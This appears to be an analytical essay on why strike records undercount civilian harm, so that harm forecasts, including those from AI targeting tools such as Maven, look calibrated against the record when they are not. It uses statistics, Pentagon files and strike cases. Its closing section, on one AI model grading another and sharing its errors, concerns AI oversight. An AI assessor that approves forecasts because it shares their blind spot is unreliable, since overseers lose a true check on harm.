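Even a perfect map of damaged buildings would not show how many people died in them. In Raqqa, the UN analysts' damage marks matched 45% of 24,689 building outlines, or about 11,200 buildings. Airwars and Amnesty counted 1,600 deaths, roughly one for every seven damaged buildings, but at least 32 of those deaths were in a single five-storey building. From above, its rubble might look much like that of an empty block. Investigators can use damage maps to decide where to go, but they still need to visit the sites.

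### Four ways to connect the forecast and the record

A high score against the record is stronger or weaker evidence of an accurate forecast depending on how the forecast and the record are connected. Four arrangements are possible, and they differ in how easily both can contain the same error.

| Arrangement | How it works | Public evidence of military use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecaster and assessor | Different people or software use different information | Yes, but rare; site visits after a strike come closest |
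| Shared sensors | Different people or software use the same video, images or data | Yes, and common |
| One model for both jobs | The same model forecasts harm and later judges whether it occurred | None for a complete system |
| Model retrained on its own assessments | A model learns from outcomes that it recorded itself | None |

Planners and reviewers of a strike normally use some of the same sensors, such as overhead video. With Maven's civilian environment layer, they could also share background data. If the layer wrongly showed a school as an empty warehouse, planners would expect few civilians there, and reviewers who consulted the same layer would have less reason to look for any.

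Maven is the most plausible place for one model to do both jobs, because it already hosts targeting tools and has hosted the pilot assistant. But a platform can run many separate models, so two tools on Maven may not share one. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* lists post-strike assessment as one of six stages in which militaries use AI. It illustrates the stages with a fictional attack, which is not evidence that any particular force lets a model decide whether civilians died.

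There is no public evidence that any military retrains a harm-forecasting model on its own assessments. The nearest thing is a recommendation in a study that the Center of Excellence commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation. The institute advised commands to feed assessment results into planning and targeting, and to use AI to analyse the data. Commands can do both without retraining a model. If a command did retrain one on its assessments, the model could learn to treat strikes as safe because nobody had recorded their victims.

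The institute also concluded that a large war may require estimates of overall harm instead of a review of each incident. Such estimates might well give a better total, but they would not provide an outcome for each strike, so no one could score individual forecasts. According to the Department of War, work on a central repository for civilian harm data stalled in 2025, when the department ended the project for a new data platform.

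### Which strikes used AI?

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify threats. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Department of Defense accepted that the strikes had killed a civilian and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

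When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a Central Command spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

The second statement undercuts the first. It concerned only one strike, but the command had investigated that strike, and a senior official had publicly described the use of AI that night. The command is unlikely to know more about strikes that drew less attention. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

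Without this information, nobody can list the cases the AI handled, so nobody can grade it. Even a much cruder comparison, between strikes with AI and strikes without it, depends on accurate labels. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of AI-assisted strikes and 10% of other strikes harm civilians, and that the two groups are the same size. If the log mislabels 30% of each group, the apparent rates become 17% and 13%. If the labels are random, both rates become 15%.

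By 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Project Maven, had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If the strike log included that disclosure, a reviewer could at least separate the two groups. The log would also need the model's version, because a good record for one model is limited evidence about its replacement. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release.

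### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, most of them children, according to The Intercept. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

Central Command was using Maven and Claude to generate targets that day, so AI may have had some part in the strike. It is not known whether either system proposed the school as a target, or whether anyone relied on an AI output when approving the attack. Even if Maven supported almost every strike in the campaign, it may not have caused this error, because a person working from an old map could make the same mistake.

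The military's investigation, which might answer the question, opened in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still demanding the results in July. Officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff of the Center of Excellence could not investigate the case. UN-backed experts have since cited the attack as a possible US war crime, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, but a legal finding about the strike would not by itself identify the source of the error.

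To establish AI's role, investigators would need to know who or what first proposed the target, which data described the building, and what the approving officer saw. To assess any harm forecast, they would also need the collateral damage estimate, if anyone made one. An estimate of zero would be terribly wrong, but a single case can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated.

### Somalia before and after Maven

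The military introduced Maven at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars had no list of AI-assisted strikes, so it compared alleged US strikes and civilian casualties in the two years before Maven's introduction with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

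| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike, at least | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Deaths tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. The increase in harm per strike is smaller and less certain. The rounded shares imply about nine harmful strikes before Maven and at least 31 after it. The share of strikes that were harmful rose by about six percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of four points to a rise of 17, so chance alone could explain the increase.

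Policy also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the risk in each one, even without AI.

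Maven may have contributed to the rise in strikes, since the Pentagon wanted it to find more targets faster. More strikes can increase total deaths even if the system makes each one slightly safer. But nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. The headline of The Intercept's version, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), gives the correct order of events, but the data don't show that AI caused the rise in deaths. They also don't support the claim that Maven reduced harm, although Palantir maintains that its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

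### The case that AI could reduce harm

Larry Lewis, the CNA analyst who found that nobody had calibrated the military's estimates, thinks AI could protect civilians if militaries built it for that purpose. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) starts from CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents. In Afghanistan, the US military had assumed that civilians died because they were near a valid target, but in about half of the incidents, troops had mistaken the civilians for fighters and targeted them. A more precise weapon doesn't prevent those deaths, because the error is in identifying the target.

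Lewis and Ilachinski propose starting with four functions. Software could watch the area around a target and send an alert when more people appear, which a crew concentrating on the target may miss. It could compare the images used for a collateral damage estimate with newer ones and point out changes, such as extra vehicles beside a building. It could warn a crew that they are no longer following the vehicle they started with. And it could recognise protective symbols such as the red cross or red crescent, which Australian forces have already tried in field experiments.

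These tasks are more modest than forecasting deaths, and each addresses a known way in which civilians die. Some evidence also suggests that learning from incidents can reduce harm, even with imperfect records and without AI. International forces in Afghanistan began tracking civilian harm in late 2008 and changed their tactics after CNA analysed the incidents. Harm fell by 20% within the first year. When CNA noticed in January 2011 that the rate of harm was rising in several types of operation, headquarters changed its practices and the rate came back down.

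No comparable results exist for the proposed AI functions, and Lewis and Ilachinski present their work as a first step. They also saw no militaries seeking to field tools for their value in protecting civilians. Militaries could test the alerts on archived video from strikes where investigators on the ground later established who had been present, and count missed civilians and false alarms. The test would have to include cases where the video showed nobody. Before the 2017 strike in Mosul, for example, software that compares new images with old ones would have had no recent video because of bad weather.

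## What calibration against an incomplete record shows

There are few archived cases in which investigators have established who was present, so anyone grading a harm forecast usually has only the record. A little algebra shows how much a recorded rate can differ from the true one, and why nobody can calculate the difference from the record alone.

### The recorded rate and the true rate

The true rate, q, is the share of all strikes that harmed civilians. The recorded rate, r, is the share of all strikes recorded as harmful. The detection rate, d, is the share of strikes that harmed civilians that were recorded as harmful. The false-alarm rate, a, is the share of harmless strikes that were recorded as harmful.

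A strike can end up on the harmful side of the record in two ways. Either it harmed civilians and somebody recorded that, which happens in a share dq of all strikes, or it harmed nobody and somebody recorded harm by mistake, which happens in a share a(1 − q). Adding the two gives the recorded rate:

r = dq + a(1 − q)

Collecting the terms in q gives r − a = q(d − a), and therefore:

q = (r − a) / (d − a)

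This fails if d equals a. The record would then show harm equally often for harmful and harmless strikes, so it would contain no information about q.

Epidemiologists have used the same formula since 1978 to correct disease rates for imperfect tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues derive it step by step in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Their sensitivity is d, and their specificity is 1 − a.

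By the coalition's data, one strike in 157 in Iraq killed civilians, while Khan and Gopal found one in five on the ground. With r = 1/157, q = 1/5 and no false alarms, d is r/q, or about 3%, so the record would show roughly one in 31 harmful strikes. This is only an illustration, because the two rates cover different areas. If the true national rate were 4%, d would be about 16%.

### How the wrong forecast gets the better score

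Suppose the recorded rate of harm is 1 in 157 strikes, or 0.64%, but the true rate is 20%. A forecaster who gives every strike a 0.64% probability of harm is perfectly calibrated to the record, even though a forecaster who gives every strike 20% is the one calibrated to the true rate.

If every strike gets the same forecast c, and harm occurs at rate m, the Brier score is m(1 − c)² + (1 − m)c². This equals m(1 − m) + (c − m)². The first term does not depend on c, and the second is the penalty for a forecast that differs from m.

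| Forecast for every strike | Brier score on the record | Brier score on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64% | 0.006 | 0.197 |
| 20% | 0.044 | 0.160 |

Lower scores are better, so under self-grading the wrong forecaster beats the right one by a factor of about seven. When the forecasts are scored against the true outcomes, the right forecaster wins. The two scores differ by 0.037 in both cases, which is the square of the difference between the forecasts. The ratio is so large on the record only because recorded harm is rare, which makes the winning score tiny.

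A forecaster who gave every strike a probability of zero would score 0.0064 against the record. The calibrated forecast, which matches the recorded rate, would score 0.0063, so the score barely distinguishes the two.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem label noise. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that, under a common model of random labelling errors, probabilities that are correct for the noisy labels are not calibrated to the clean ones. That model spreads errors evenly over the possible labels, which pulls every probability towards even odds, whereas a record that only misses harm pulls forecasts of harm towards zero.

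### Why a record cannot reveal its own miss rate

In a campaign of 14,000 strikes, very different true rates could produce the same 89 recorded cases, even without false alarms. An analyst might therefore not be able to spot the problem by studying the record more closely.

| True rate | Harmful strikes | Detection rate | Recorded as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64% | 89 | 100% | 89 |
| 1% | 140 | 64% | 89 |
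| 4% | 560 | 16% | 89 |
| 20% | 2,800 | 3.2% | 89 |
| 100% | 14,000 | 0.64% | 89 |

The table could have as many rows as we like, because we can pair any true rate q from r to 100% with a detection rate d = r/q. That detection rate is always possible, since it lies between r and 100%, and dq always equals r. If strikes are independent, each one has the same probability, r, of appearing in the record as harmful, whichever q we choose. Any particular record is therefore equally probable under every row, so no statistical method can distinguish between the rows. Speybroeck, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2012) write in *Misclassification errors in prevalence estimation* that nobody can calculate three unknown quantities from one equation.

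More data of the same kind would make the forecaster more certain about r but not about q. With 89 harmful cases recorded in 14,000 strikes, the 95% interval for the recorded rate is about 0.52–0.78%. With a hundred times as many strikes and the same recorded rate, it would shrink to about 0.62–0.65%, but the true rate could still be anything from the recorded rate to 100%.

The war in Iran is a more extreme case. The Contrarian's *Civilian Deaths Still Shadow Precision Warfare* reports more than 13,600 strikes. If Central Command's one open investigation became the only case recorded as harmful, r would be about 0.007%. That figure alone would be compatible with either a nearly harmless campaign or a terrible one.

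A record can set some limits on how many strikes were harmful if the forecaster sorts strikes into groups. In the invented table of 1,250 strikes in the opening section, the record showed harm in 1%, 10% and 40% of three groups. Suppose there are no false alarms and the detection rate d is the same in every group. Then d must be at least 40%, because a lower rate would imply more than 50 harmful strikes in the riskiest group, which has only 50 strikes. So at most 125 of the 1,250 strikes harmed civilians, compared with 50 in the record. This limit depends on d being the same in every group, which the record can't confirm, and detection rates often differ between kinds of strike.

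An analyst who knew that every strike in some group had harmed civilians could estimate d from the share of those strikes recorded as harming civilians. But that knowledge would have to come from a source other than the record.

### False alarms push the other way

A record can also contain harm that never happened. Speybroeck and colleagues give an example from disease testing in which 20% of people are infected. A test that finds 80% of infections and never gives a false alarm shows a rate of 16%. A test that finds every infection but wrongly flags 10% of healthy people shows 28%. A test with both faults shows 24%, so even a test that misses a fifth of infections can overstate the total.

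When harm is rare, even a low false-alarm rate has a large effect on the record, because it applies to so many harmless strikes. In a hypothetical campaign of 10,000 strikes, 100 harmed civilians. The record includes 50 of those, and it also wrongly lists harm for 0.5% of the other 9,900, which adds about 50 false cases. The recorded rate of harm is 1%, which is correct, but half of the entries are wrong and half of the harmful strikes are missing. A constant forecast of 1% would correctly score well on calibration, but forecasts that tried to identify the dangerous strikes would be graded against a list that is half wrong.

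If we allow for false alarms, the true rate in Iraq could be lower than the recorded rate. It would be zero if all 89 cases were mistakes. The record alone then doesn't rule out any true rate, but it does limit the false alarms. As long as harmful strikes are more likely than harmless ones to be recorded as harmful, the false-alarm rate a can't exceed the recorded rate r, which is 0.64% here.

If the true rate was 20%, however, false alarms would make the coalition's record even less complete. If 36 of the 89 accepted cases were wrong, the record would contain only 53 of 2,800 harmful strikes, and d would fall from 3.2% to 1.9%. Lieutenant General Townsend's complaint about inflated reports is a different objection, because it concerns the outside count and therefore q.

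### Correcting for a known miss rate

A steady miss rate does little damage if it is known, because forecasters can correct for it. If outside investigators established that the record included half of all harmful strikes and no false alarms, a forecaster could double the recorded shares of 1%, 10% and 40% to get 2%, 20% and 80%. The ranking of the three groups wouldn't change.

The correction also works for forecasts fitted case by case. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) replaces each recorded label with a corrected value that equals the true label on average, so a forecaster's expected score is also correct. With d at 50% and no false alarms, a strike recorded as harmful would count as two and every other strike as zero, even though two is not a possible label for a single strike. The guarantee holds when the error rates are known.

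*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) requires only the average label noise within each band of forecast probabilities, not knowledge of which labels are wrong. For harm forecasts, that would mean one set of error rates for strikes forecast at around 1%, another for those at around 10%, and so on. But errors in a military record are more complicated than the paper's noise model, which assumes that labels flip at random and that every wrong answer is equally likely.

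*LWCal* (2026) avoids estimating the error rates by giving less weight to cases in which the recorded label contradicts the model's score. This can help if the model is good and the labels contain random mistakes, but it would be risky for a harm record. A strike that the model gave a 1% chance of harm and the military later accepted as harmful would lose weight, even though it may be the best evidence of a danger the model overlooked. The paper's general advice is sounder. It recommends treating calibration labels as data of limited reliability, rather than as ground truth by default.

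So we have to estimate d from outside data, and those estimates have errors too. By the time Khan spoke to Airwars about the survey, the coalition had acknowledged none of the deaths in it, including those from the six harmful strikes that its own log tied it to most closely. Taken literally, that makes d zero, which is inconsistent with the 89 cases the coalition did record. But six strikes is a small sample, and a coalition that detected 39% of harmful strikes would still miss all six about 5% of the time. If we take 39% as a generous upper limit and assume that it applies to the whole of Iraq, the true national rate would be at least 1.6%, two and a half times the official one. That is a much weaker claim than "31 times", but it doesn't depend on the three areas having the same rate of harm as the rest of the country, only on the coalition having been about as good at detecting harm elsewhere.

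An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how much uncertainty a small outside check can add. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had compared the same kind of test with a more reliable one and found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for these errors cuts the estimate to 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably false. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because the separate study included only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive.

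An error rate measured in one place also has to hold in the place where it is applied. According to the 2018 study that Larry Lewis co-authored, civilian deaths were especially hard to detect in Iraq and Syria, where strikes hit buildings and there were few or no US troops on the ground. A detection rate from Afghanistan, where many more US troops were present, could therefore be too high for Raqqa.

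The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer, which exposes a bad assumption. If 5% of people test positive on a test that wrongly flags 10% of healthy people and finds 80% of infections, the corrected rate is −7%. (Speybroeck and colleagues print −48%, which doesn't follow from their own numbers.) They recommend replacing fixed error rates with plausible ranges and reporting the results under several scenarios. For Iraq, with no false alarms, detection rates of 10% to 50% would give true rates from 6.4% down to 1.3%. Reporting that wide range is more honest than reporting 0.64% with a narrow interval.

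### The claim that planned strikes rarely caused harm

In November 2011, the law professor Gregory McNeal posted *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, a paper with what looks like an accuracy figure for the US military's collateral damage estimates. According to McNeal, the process aims to keep the probability of killing or seriously wounding non-combatants below 10%, and fewer than 1% of the pre-planned operations that followed it caused collateral damage. Opinio Juris' *Greg McNeal on Collateral Damage and Targeted Killing* (2011) quotes a legal scholar who thought the paper "should be required reading" in debates about targeted killing.

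The 1% is a recorded rate, so its value depends on who recorded the outcomes and how. In *Guest Post*, written for the website Lawfare, McNeal attributes the figure to operations under Central Command. He lists his sources as interviews, documents released through lawsuits and information requests, training materials, leaked files and press accounts. Neither that post nor his summary of the paper gives the number of strikes, the period they cover, or how anyone established whether civilians had died. McNeal adds "assuming my statistics and description are accurate". Only the military would have had a full list of the strikes that followed its procedure, so the count of harmful ones very probably came from the military too.

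The sample may well have been large. McNeal attributes 70% of the harmful cases to failures to identify the target correctly, 22% to weapon malfunctions and 8% to a deliberate decision to accept the harm. If these are rounded shares of actual incidents, there were at least 37 incidents, since no smaller number gives all three percentages. At a rate below 1%, that implies more than 3,700 operations. Sampling error would then be a minor concern, but the unknown detection rate would remain a problem however large the sample.

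Even a poor record could support the military's more modest aim. If the record has no false alarms and shows at least a tenth of the harmful strikes, a recorded rate below 1% implies a true rate below 10%. To conclude that the true rate was also below 1%, we would need a record that missed almost nothing, or a recorded rate far enough below 1% to allow for the misses. McNeal suggested that the figure might also make the CIA's claims of no civilian casualties more credible, especially if the CIA followed the same method. But following a similar procedure before a strike doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the victims afterward.

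Some independent evidence supports McNeal. Marc Garlasco investigated air strikes on the ground in Afghanistan for Human Rights Watch, which had no reason to favour the Air Force. In PBS's *U.S. Considers Ways to Prevent Civilian Deaths While Battling Afghan Insurgency*, he says that the Air Force had "basically removed civilian casualties as a problem" in pre-planned strikes there. Civilian casualties occurred mainly when small units met the enemy and called for air support. Garlasco gave no rate, but his finding makes a low rate for planned strikes in Afghanistan more believable. It is little evidence of a low rate in other wars, or for strikes that didn't follow the procedure.

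Even with a perfect record, though, the 1% would measure how often planned strikes did harm, not how well anyone had forecast it. The Joint Staff's 2009 training briefing, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, states that the method does not account for weapon malfunctions, delivery errors, changed tactics or unknown civilians passing through. The method also requires analysts to identify the target correctly before they estimate anything else. By McNeal's figures, then, 92% of the harmful incidents came from causes that the estimate either leaves out or assumes are absent.

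McNeal gives the example of a bomb that the military can expect to kill everyone in two rooms of a building and nobody in a third. If civilians have moved into one of the first two rooms, that precision won't protect them. The Joint Staff bases the method on physics models, weapons tests and combat observations, which are good evidence about blast and fragments. Planners need other data to estimate how many people are nearby. Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team had used old census figures.

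When Defense Daily asked about statistics on the estimation software, a Pentagon spokesman replied that it was "generally not practical" to isolate one tool's effect on civilian casualties, because so many other factors influence them. Larry Lewis strongly disagreed, and pointed to differences between predicted and actual outcomes. The spokesman had a point about cause and effect, since we can't infer from a low casualty rate how many deaths the software prevented. But calibration only requires comparing what planners expected with what happened. According to Garlasco, nobody was doing that, because the international force in Afghanistan had stopped its ground investigations in 2015.

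## When the forecast and the record miss the same people

A forecaster can correct for missed harm with a single number only if the record misses about the same share of every kind of harm. Aerial video makes that unlikely because it shows a man pushing a cart down a road far better than a family asleep under a roof. Planners often use the same kind of video before a strike to judge whether anyone is there.

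On 6 January 2017, an air strike hit the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul, where US planners believed foreign fighters had a headquarters. They had prepared the strike in advance and expected no civilian casualties, but 16 civilians died. When reports of the deaths spread online, military reviewers watched the one minute and 22 seconds of footage from after the strike. They saw no dead or injured civilians and rejected the reports, so for more than three years the record agreed with the forecast. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, reconstructed the case from the military's files, videos and interviews with survivors. The military accepted the deaths in September 2020, after years of follow-up by The New York Times.

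### What makes a blind spot shared

A shared blind spot is a kind of harm that both the forecast and the record tend to miss, for the same reason. The two sets of errors are related if, among strikes that harmed civilians, the record misses a larger share of those the forecaster had rated safe than of the rest. For the blind spot to be shared, the misses must also have a common cause, such as a roof that hid people from the camera before and after the strike.

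In a hypothetical case, 100 strikes harmed civilians. The forecaster had rated 50 of them risky and 50 safe, and the record omits 50 of the 100.

| | Missed among the 50 rated risky | Missed among the 50 rated safe | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Shared blind spot | 5 | 45 | 50% |

In both rows, the forecaster wrongly rated 50 harmful strikes as safe. Someone grading the forecasts would discover 25 of these failures if the errors were independent, but only five if the forecast and the record shared a blind spot. The overall detection rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

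The top row shows a plain undercount. The record omits a lot of harm, but it is no more likely to omit harm the forecaster failed to predict, so doubling the recorded rates would correct it. The forecast and the record could also both show half the true rate for every kind of strike. They would then agree and both be wrong, but riskier strikes would still have higher forecasts, and doubling both sets of rates would correct them.

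Deliberate concealment is harder to distinguish. An analyst who captured strike imagery told Khan anonymously that superiors would often "tell the cameras to look somewhere else" when they knew they had hit a bad target. People have the most reason to hide strikes that went worse than planned, so concealment can produce numbers like those in the bottom row. But concealment happens because someone who knows or suspects that civilians died decides to hide it, and better cameras don't help if that person has them pointed away from the strike.

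### Vehicles and houses

The damage is easiest to see by comparing two kinds of target. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a force carries out 1,000 strikes on vehicles and 1,000 on houses, and its record contains no false alarms.

| | Vehicles | Houses |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes that harmed civilians | 100 | 300 |
| True rate of harm | 10% | 30% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 2% |
| Strikes recorded as harmful | 50 | 6 |
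| Recorded rate of harm | 5% | 0.6% |

A forecaster who gives every vehicle strike a 5% chance of civilian harm and every house strike 0.6% is perfectly calibrated to the record in both classes. These forecasts make house strikes look about eight times safer than vehicle strikes, but house strikes actually harm civilians three times as often, in 30% of cases instead of 10%. A commander who relied on the forecasts and could attack the same man in his car or at home would choose his home. A system that learned from this record could come to prefer houses too.

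Checking the ranking against the record would not reveal the problem. These forecasts score 70% against the record but 34% against the truth, which is worse than the 50% that guessing would score.

An outside estimate of the overall detection rate wouldn't correct the forecasts either. The record contains 56 of the 400 harmful strikes, or 14%. An analyst who divided both recorded harm rates by 14% would get the correct total of 400, but would forecast rates of 36% for vehicles and 4% for houses. An analyst who measured detection only on vehicles, perhaps because they are easier to check, would get the vehicle rate right but forecast 1.2% for houses.

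The ranking can reverse even without a detection rate as extreme as 2%. With these true rates, houses look safer than vehicles whenever the detection rate for harm in houses is less than a third of the rate for vehicles. Nobody has published detection rates by type of target for a real campaign, although the Joint Staff's 2018 review suggests that harm inside buildings is harder to detect.

### Causes in the Pentagon's files

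The best evidence about why forecasts and records fail together comes from the military's own assessments of civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The New York Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments through information requests and lawsuits. The military had accepted 216 of those 1,311. Khan and her colleagues visited the sites of 60 accepted cases and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed.

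An assessment exists only if someone noticed or reported possible harm, and the reporters did not choose sites at random, so the files are better evidence of how misses happen than of how often they happen.

#### People the camera can't see

A strike near Mosul University on 15 June 2016 shows how a forecast and a record can miss the same people. The target was an Islamic State fighter on a motorcycle. It was Ramadan, and the shops and stalls were busy. Five civilians died: a man in a tree-filled courtyard, another at a fruit stand under a tarpaulin, a third under the awning of an ice cream shop, and a father and daughter in a parked car. Four more people were wounded. The military recorded none of the deaths and only two injured civilians, both of whom had appeared in the footage from before the strike.

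Short footage makes this worse. Before some strikes, analysts spent as little as 11 seconds scanning the area for civilians. Footage taken afterwards often ended before rescuers carried people out, because rescuers tended to wait in case of a second strike. The shortage of surveillance aircraft could limit footage both before and after a strike, especially during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa.

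In some files, officials reasoned that a building was empty because people would leave their homes when they heard aircraft. Khan found that neighbours instead gathered in one or a few houses for safety. In the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, about 200 villagers had spent every night for a month in four houses on the edge of the settlement. In July 2016, US special operations forces bombed what they took to be staging areas for fighters. They had seen no civilians there, and they reported killing 85 fighters. The Times concluded that more than 120 civilians had died. The military's investigation estimated that between seven and 24 civilians "intermixed" with the fighters had died.

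#### An initial belief that the target is hostile

People may interpret footage to fit what they already believe. The messages from the Zerai strike mention someone helping a wounded man out of the ruins, but the military judged that he was a fighter. The belief that the building housed only fighters had shaped the forecast, and it also led the military to treat a possible sign of civilian harm as a sign of success.

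The Zerai assessment went further and cited the forecast as evidence. It started from the pre-strike finding that the building contained no civilians, then added that the strike had shown no evidence of any. This reasoning doesn't really check the forecast, because even an honest reviewer with separate video would be more likely to agree with the planners after giving weight to their conclusion.

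The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that longer surveillance doesn't always prevent mistakes. US forces watched a car and its driver for eight hours, decided they were an imminent threat and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* attributes the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. It also found that the hurried first reviews after the strike got the facts wrong. The inspector general's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved, rather than rely on those reviews.

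#### The Razzo houses

The 2015 strike on the two Razzo family houses in Mosul combined several of these problems. Khan and Gopal obtained part of the coalition's internal investigation. An intelligence source had apparently confused the houses with a former military coordination centre next door, which Islamic State had briefly occupied and then abandoned. A drone filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days. The analysts saw no weapons, but according to the report, Islamic State did not openly display them. The analysts also saw men open a gate for visitors, which they judged consistent with a headquarters.

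They also saw no women or children outdoors. Most of the filming was done in the heat of the afternoon, when almost everyone stayed inside, and women in the city rarely went out because they feared the religious police. The footage would have looked much the same whether the houses belonged to fighters or to families, so it was weak evidence for either.

After the strike, the coalition posted a video of the two houses exploding and described the houses as a car-bomb factory. It began the assessment that acknowledged the deaths only after a relative of the victims, who taught at Yale, wrote about them in The New York Times. If no relative had been able to publish in a major newspaper, the coalition might never have acknowledged the deaths, even in its internal records.

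#### Who reviews the strike, and what they ask

In many cases, the command that approved a strike also had to examine it. When a strike near Raqqa was alleged to have killed as many as nine civilians, one special operations unit responded in a single paragraph that it had reviewed its strikes in the area and found no evidence of civilian casualties.

Investigators interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two of the 1,311 cases and visited the site in one. Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, again cited the difficulty of reaching hostile territory. He also told Khan that Islamic State fighters based themselves among civilians and used them as shields. These conditions fairly explain why the forecasts were difficult, but they also mean the record was least complete where forecasts most needed checking.

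Reviewers also missed casualties because the strike logs had gaps, such as the missing hits on Qaiyara's bridge and water plant. More than half of the rejected reports in the files failed because reviewers found no matching strike or too many possible matches. In one case, an officer looked for a strike on a funeral by searching near a cemetery. The mourners had been at the dead man's family home, where Khan found that 11 people had died.

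If clerks forget log entries at random, the log undercounts, but it doesn't tend to miss the same things as the forecast. The missing entry for the bridge, however, dates from an hour when the coalition hit several targets. If hurried strikes are both harder to forecast and more likely to go unlogged, some of the forecaster's worst failures will be missing from the log.

#### Signs of a pattern

Khan compared the causes of harm in the military's files with those at the sites her team visited.

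| Share of cases in which | Military's files | Sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| The military failed to detect civilians | about 20% | 37% of accepted cases |
| Someone mistook civilians for fighters | 4% | 17% |
| Children were among the dead or injured | 27% | 62% |

The military's failure to detect civilians accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries at the visited sites. In more than half of the cases the military accepted, someone had entered the camera's view after a weapon was already on its way, though these cases made up only 10% of the casualties it acknowledged. We would expect this if reviewers mostly found the harm that a camera could see.

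Part of the difference could come from the choice of sites. Reporters may have found survivors of large strikes more easily, and large strikes are more likely to kill children. But Larry Lewis and a colleague had predicted a gap in one of these rows. In a dissenting footnote to the 2018 Joint Staff study, they said they expected the military to systematically undercount cases of mistaken identity.

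### Mistakes that a second look caught

A forecast can be badly wrong without the record missing the same people. In June 2015, planners calculated that a strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, would kill no civilians. The bombs set off a huge secondary explosion, and a military investigation found that as many as 70 people had died. Displaced families had been sheltering in abandoned houses nearby. Video of the strike showed a shock wave extending more than 750 feet, which made the danger hard to overlook.

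In other cases, the evidence was in the original footage. Before a strike in Ramadi in November 2015, the crew saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building. Analysts later reviewed 17 minutes of grainy video and concluded that the object was a child. Reviewers who watched footage of a January 2017 strike in Mosul saw four adults and four children moving in the rubble between the first and second hits, although the strike team had reported no civilians.

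A new reviewer watching the same video can correct what the first reviewer missed or misinterpreted, but cannot see anyone the camera didn't film.

### Would a second AI model help?

One possible remedy is to use one company's AI model to forecast harm and another company's model to assess what happened. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. Researchers have measured this for language models, mostly with exam questions.

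Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the answers 349 models gave to another 12,032. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than that. But accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than weak ones, including when they came from different companies and had different designs.

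Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others without an answer key. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. An AI assessor could make the same error with a harm forecast. If the forecast was based on the mistaken belief that a building was empty, and the assessor shares that belief, it will mark the forecast as correct.

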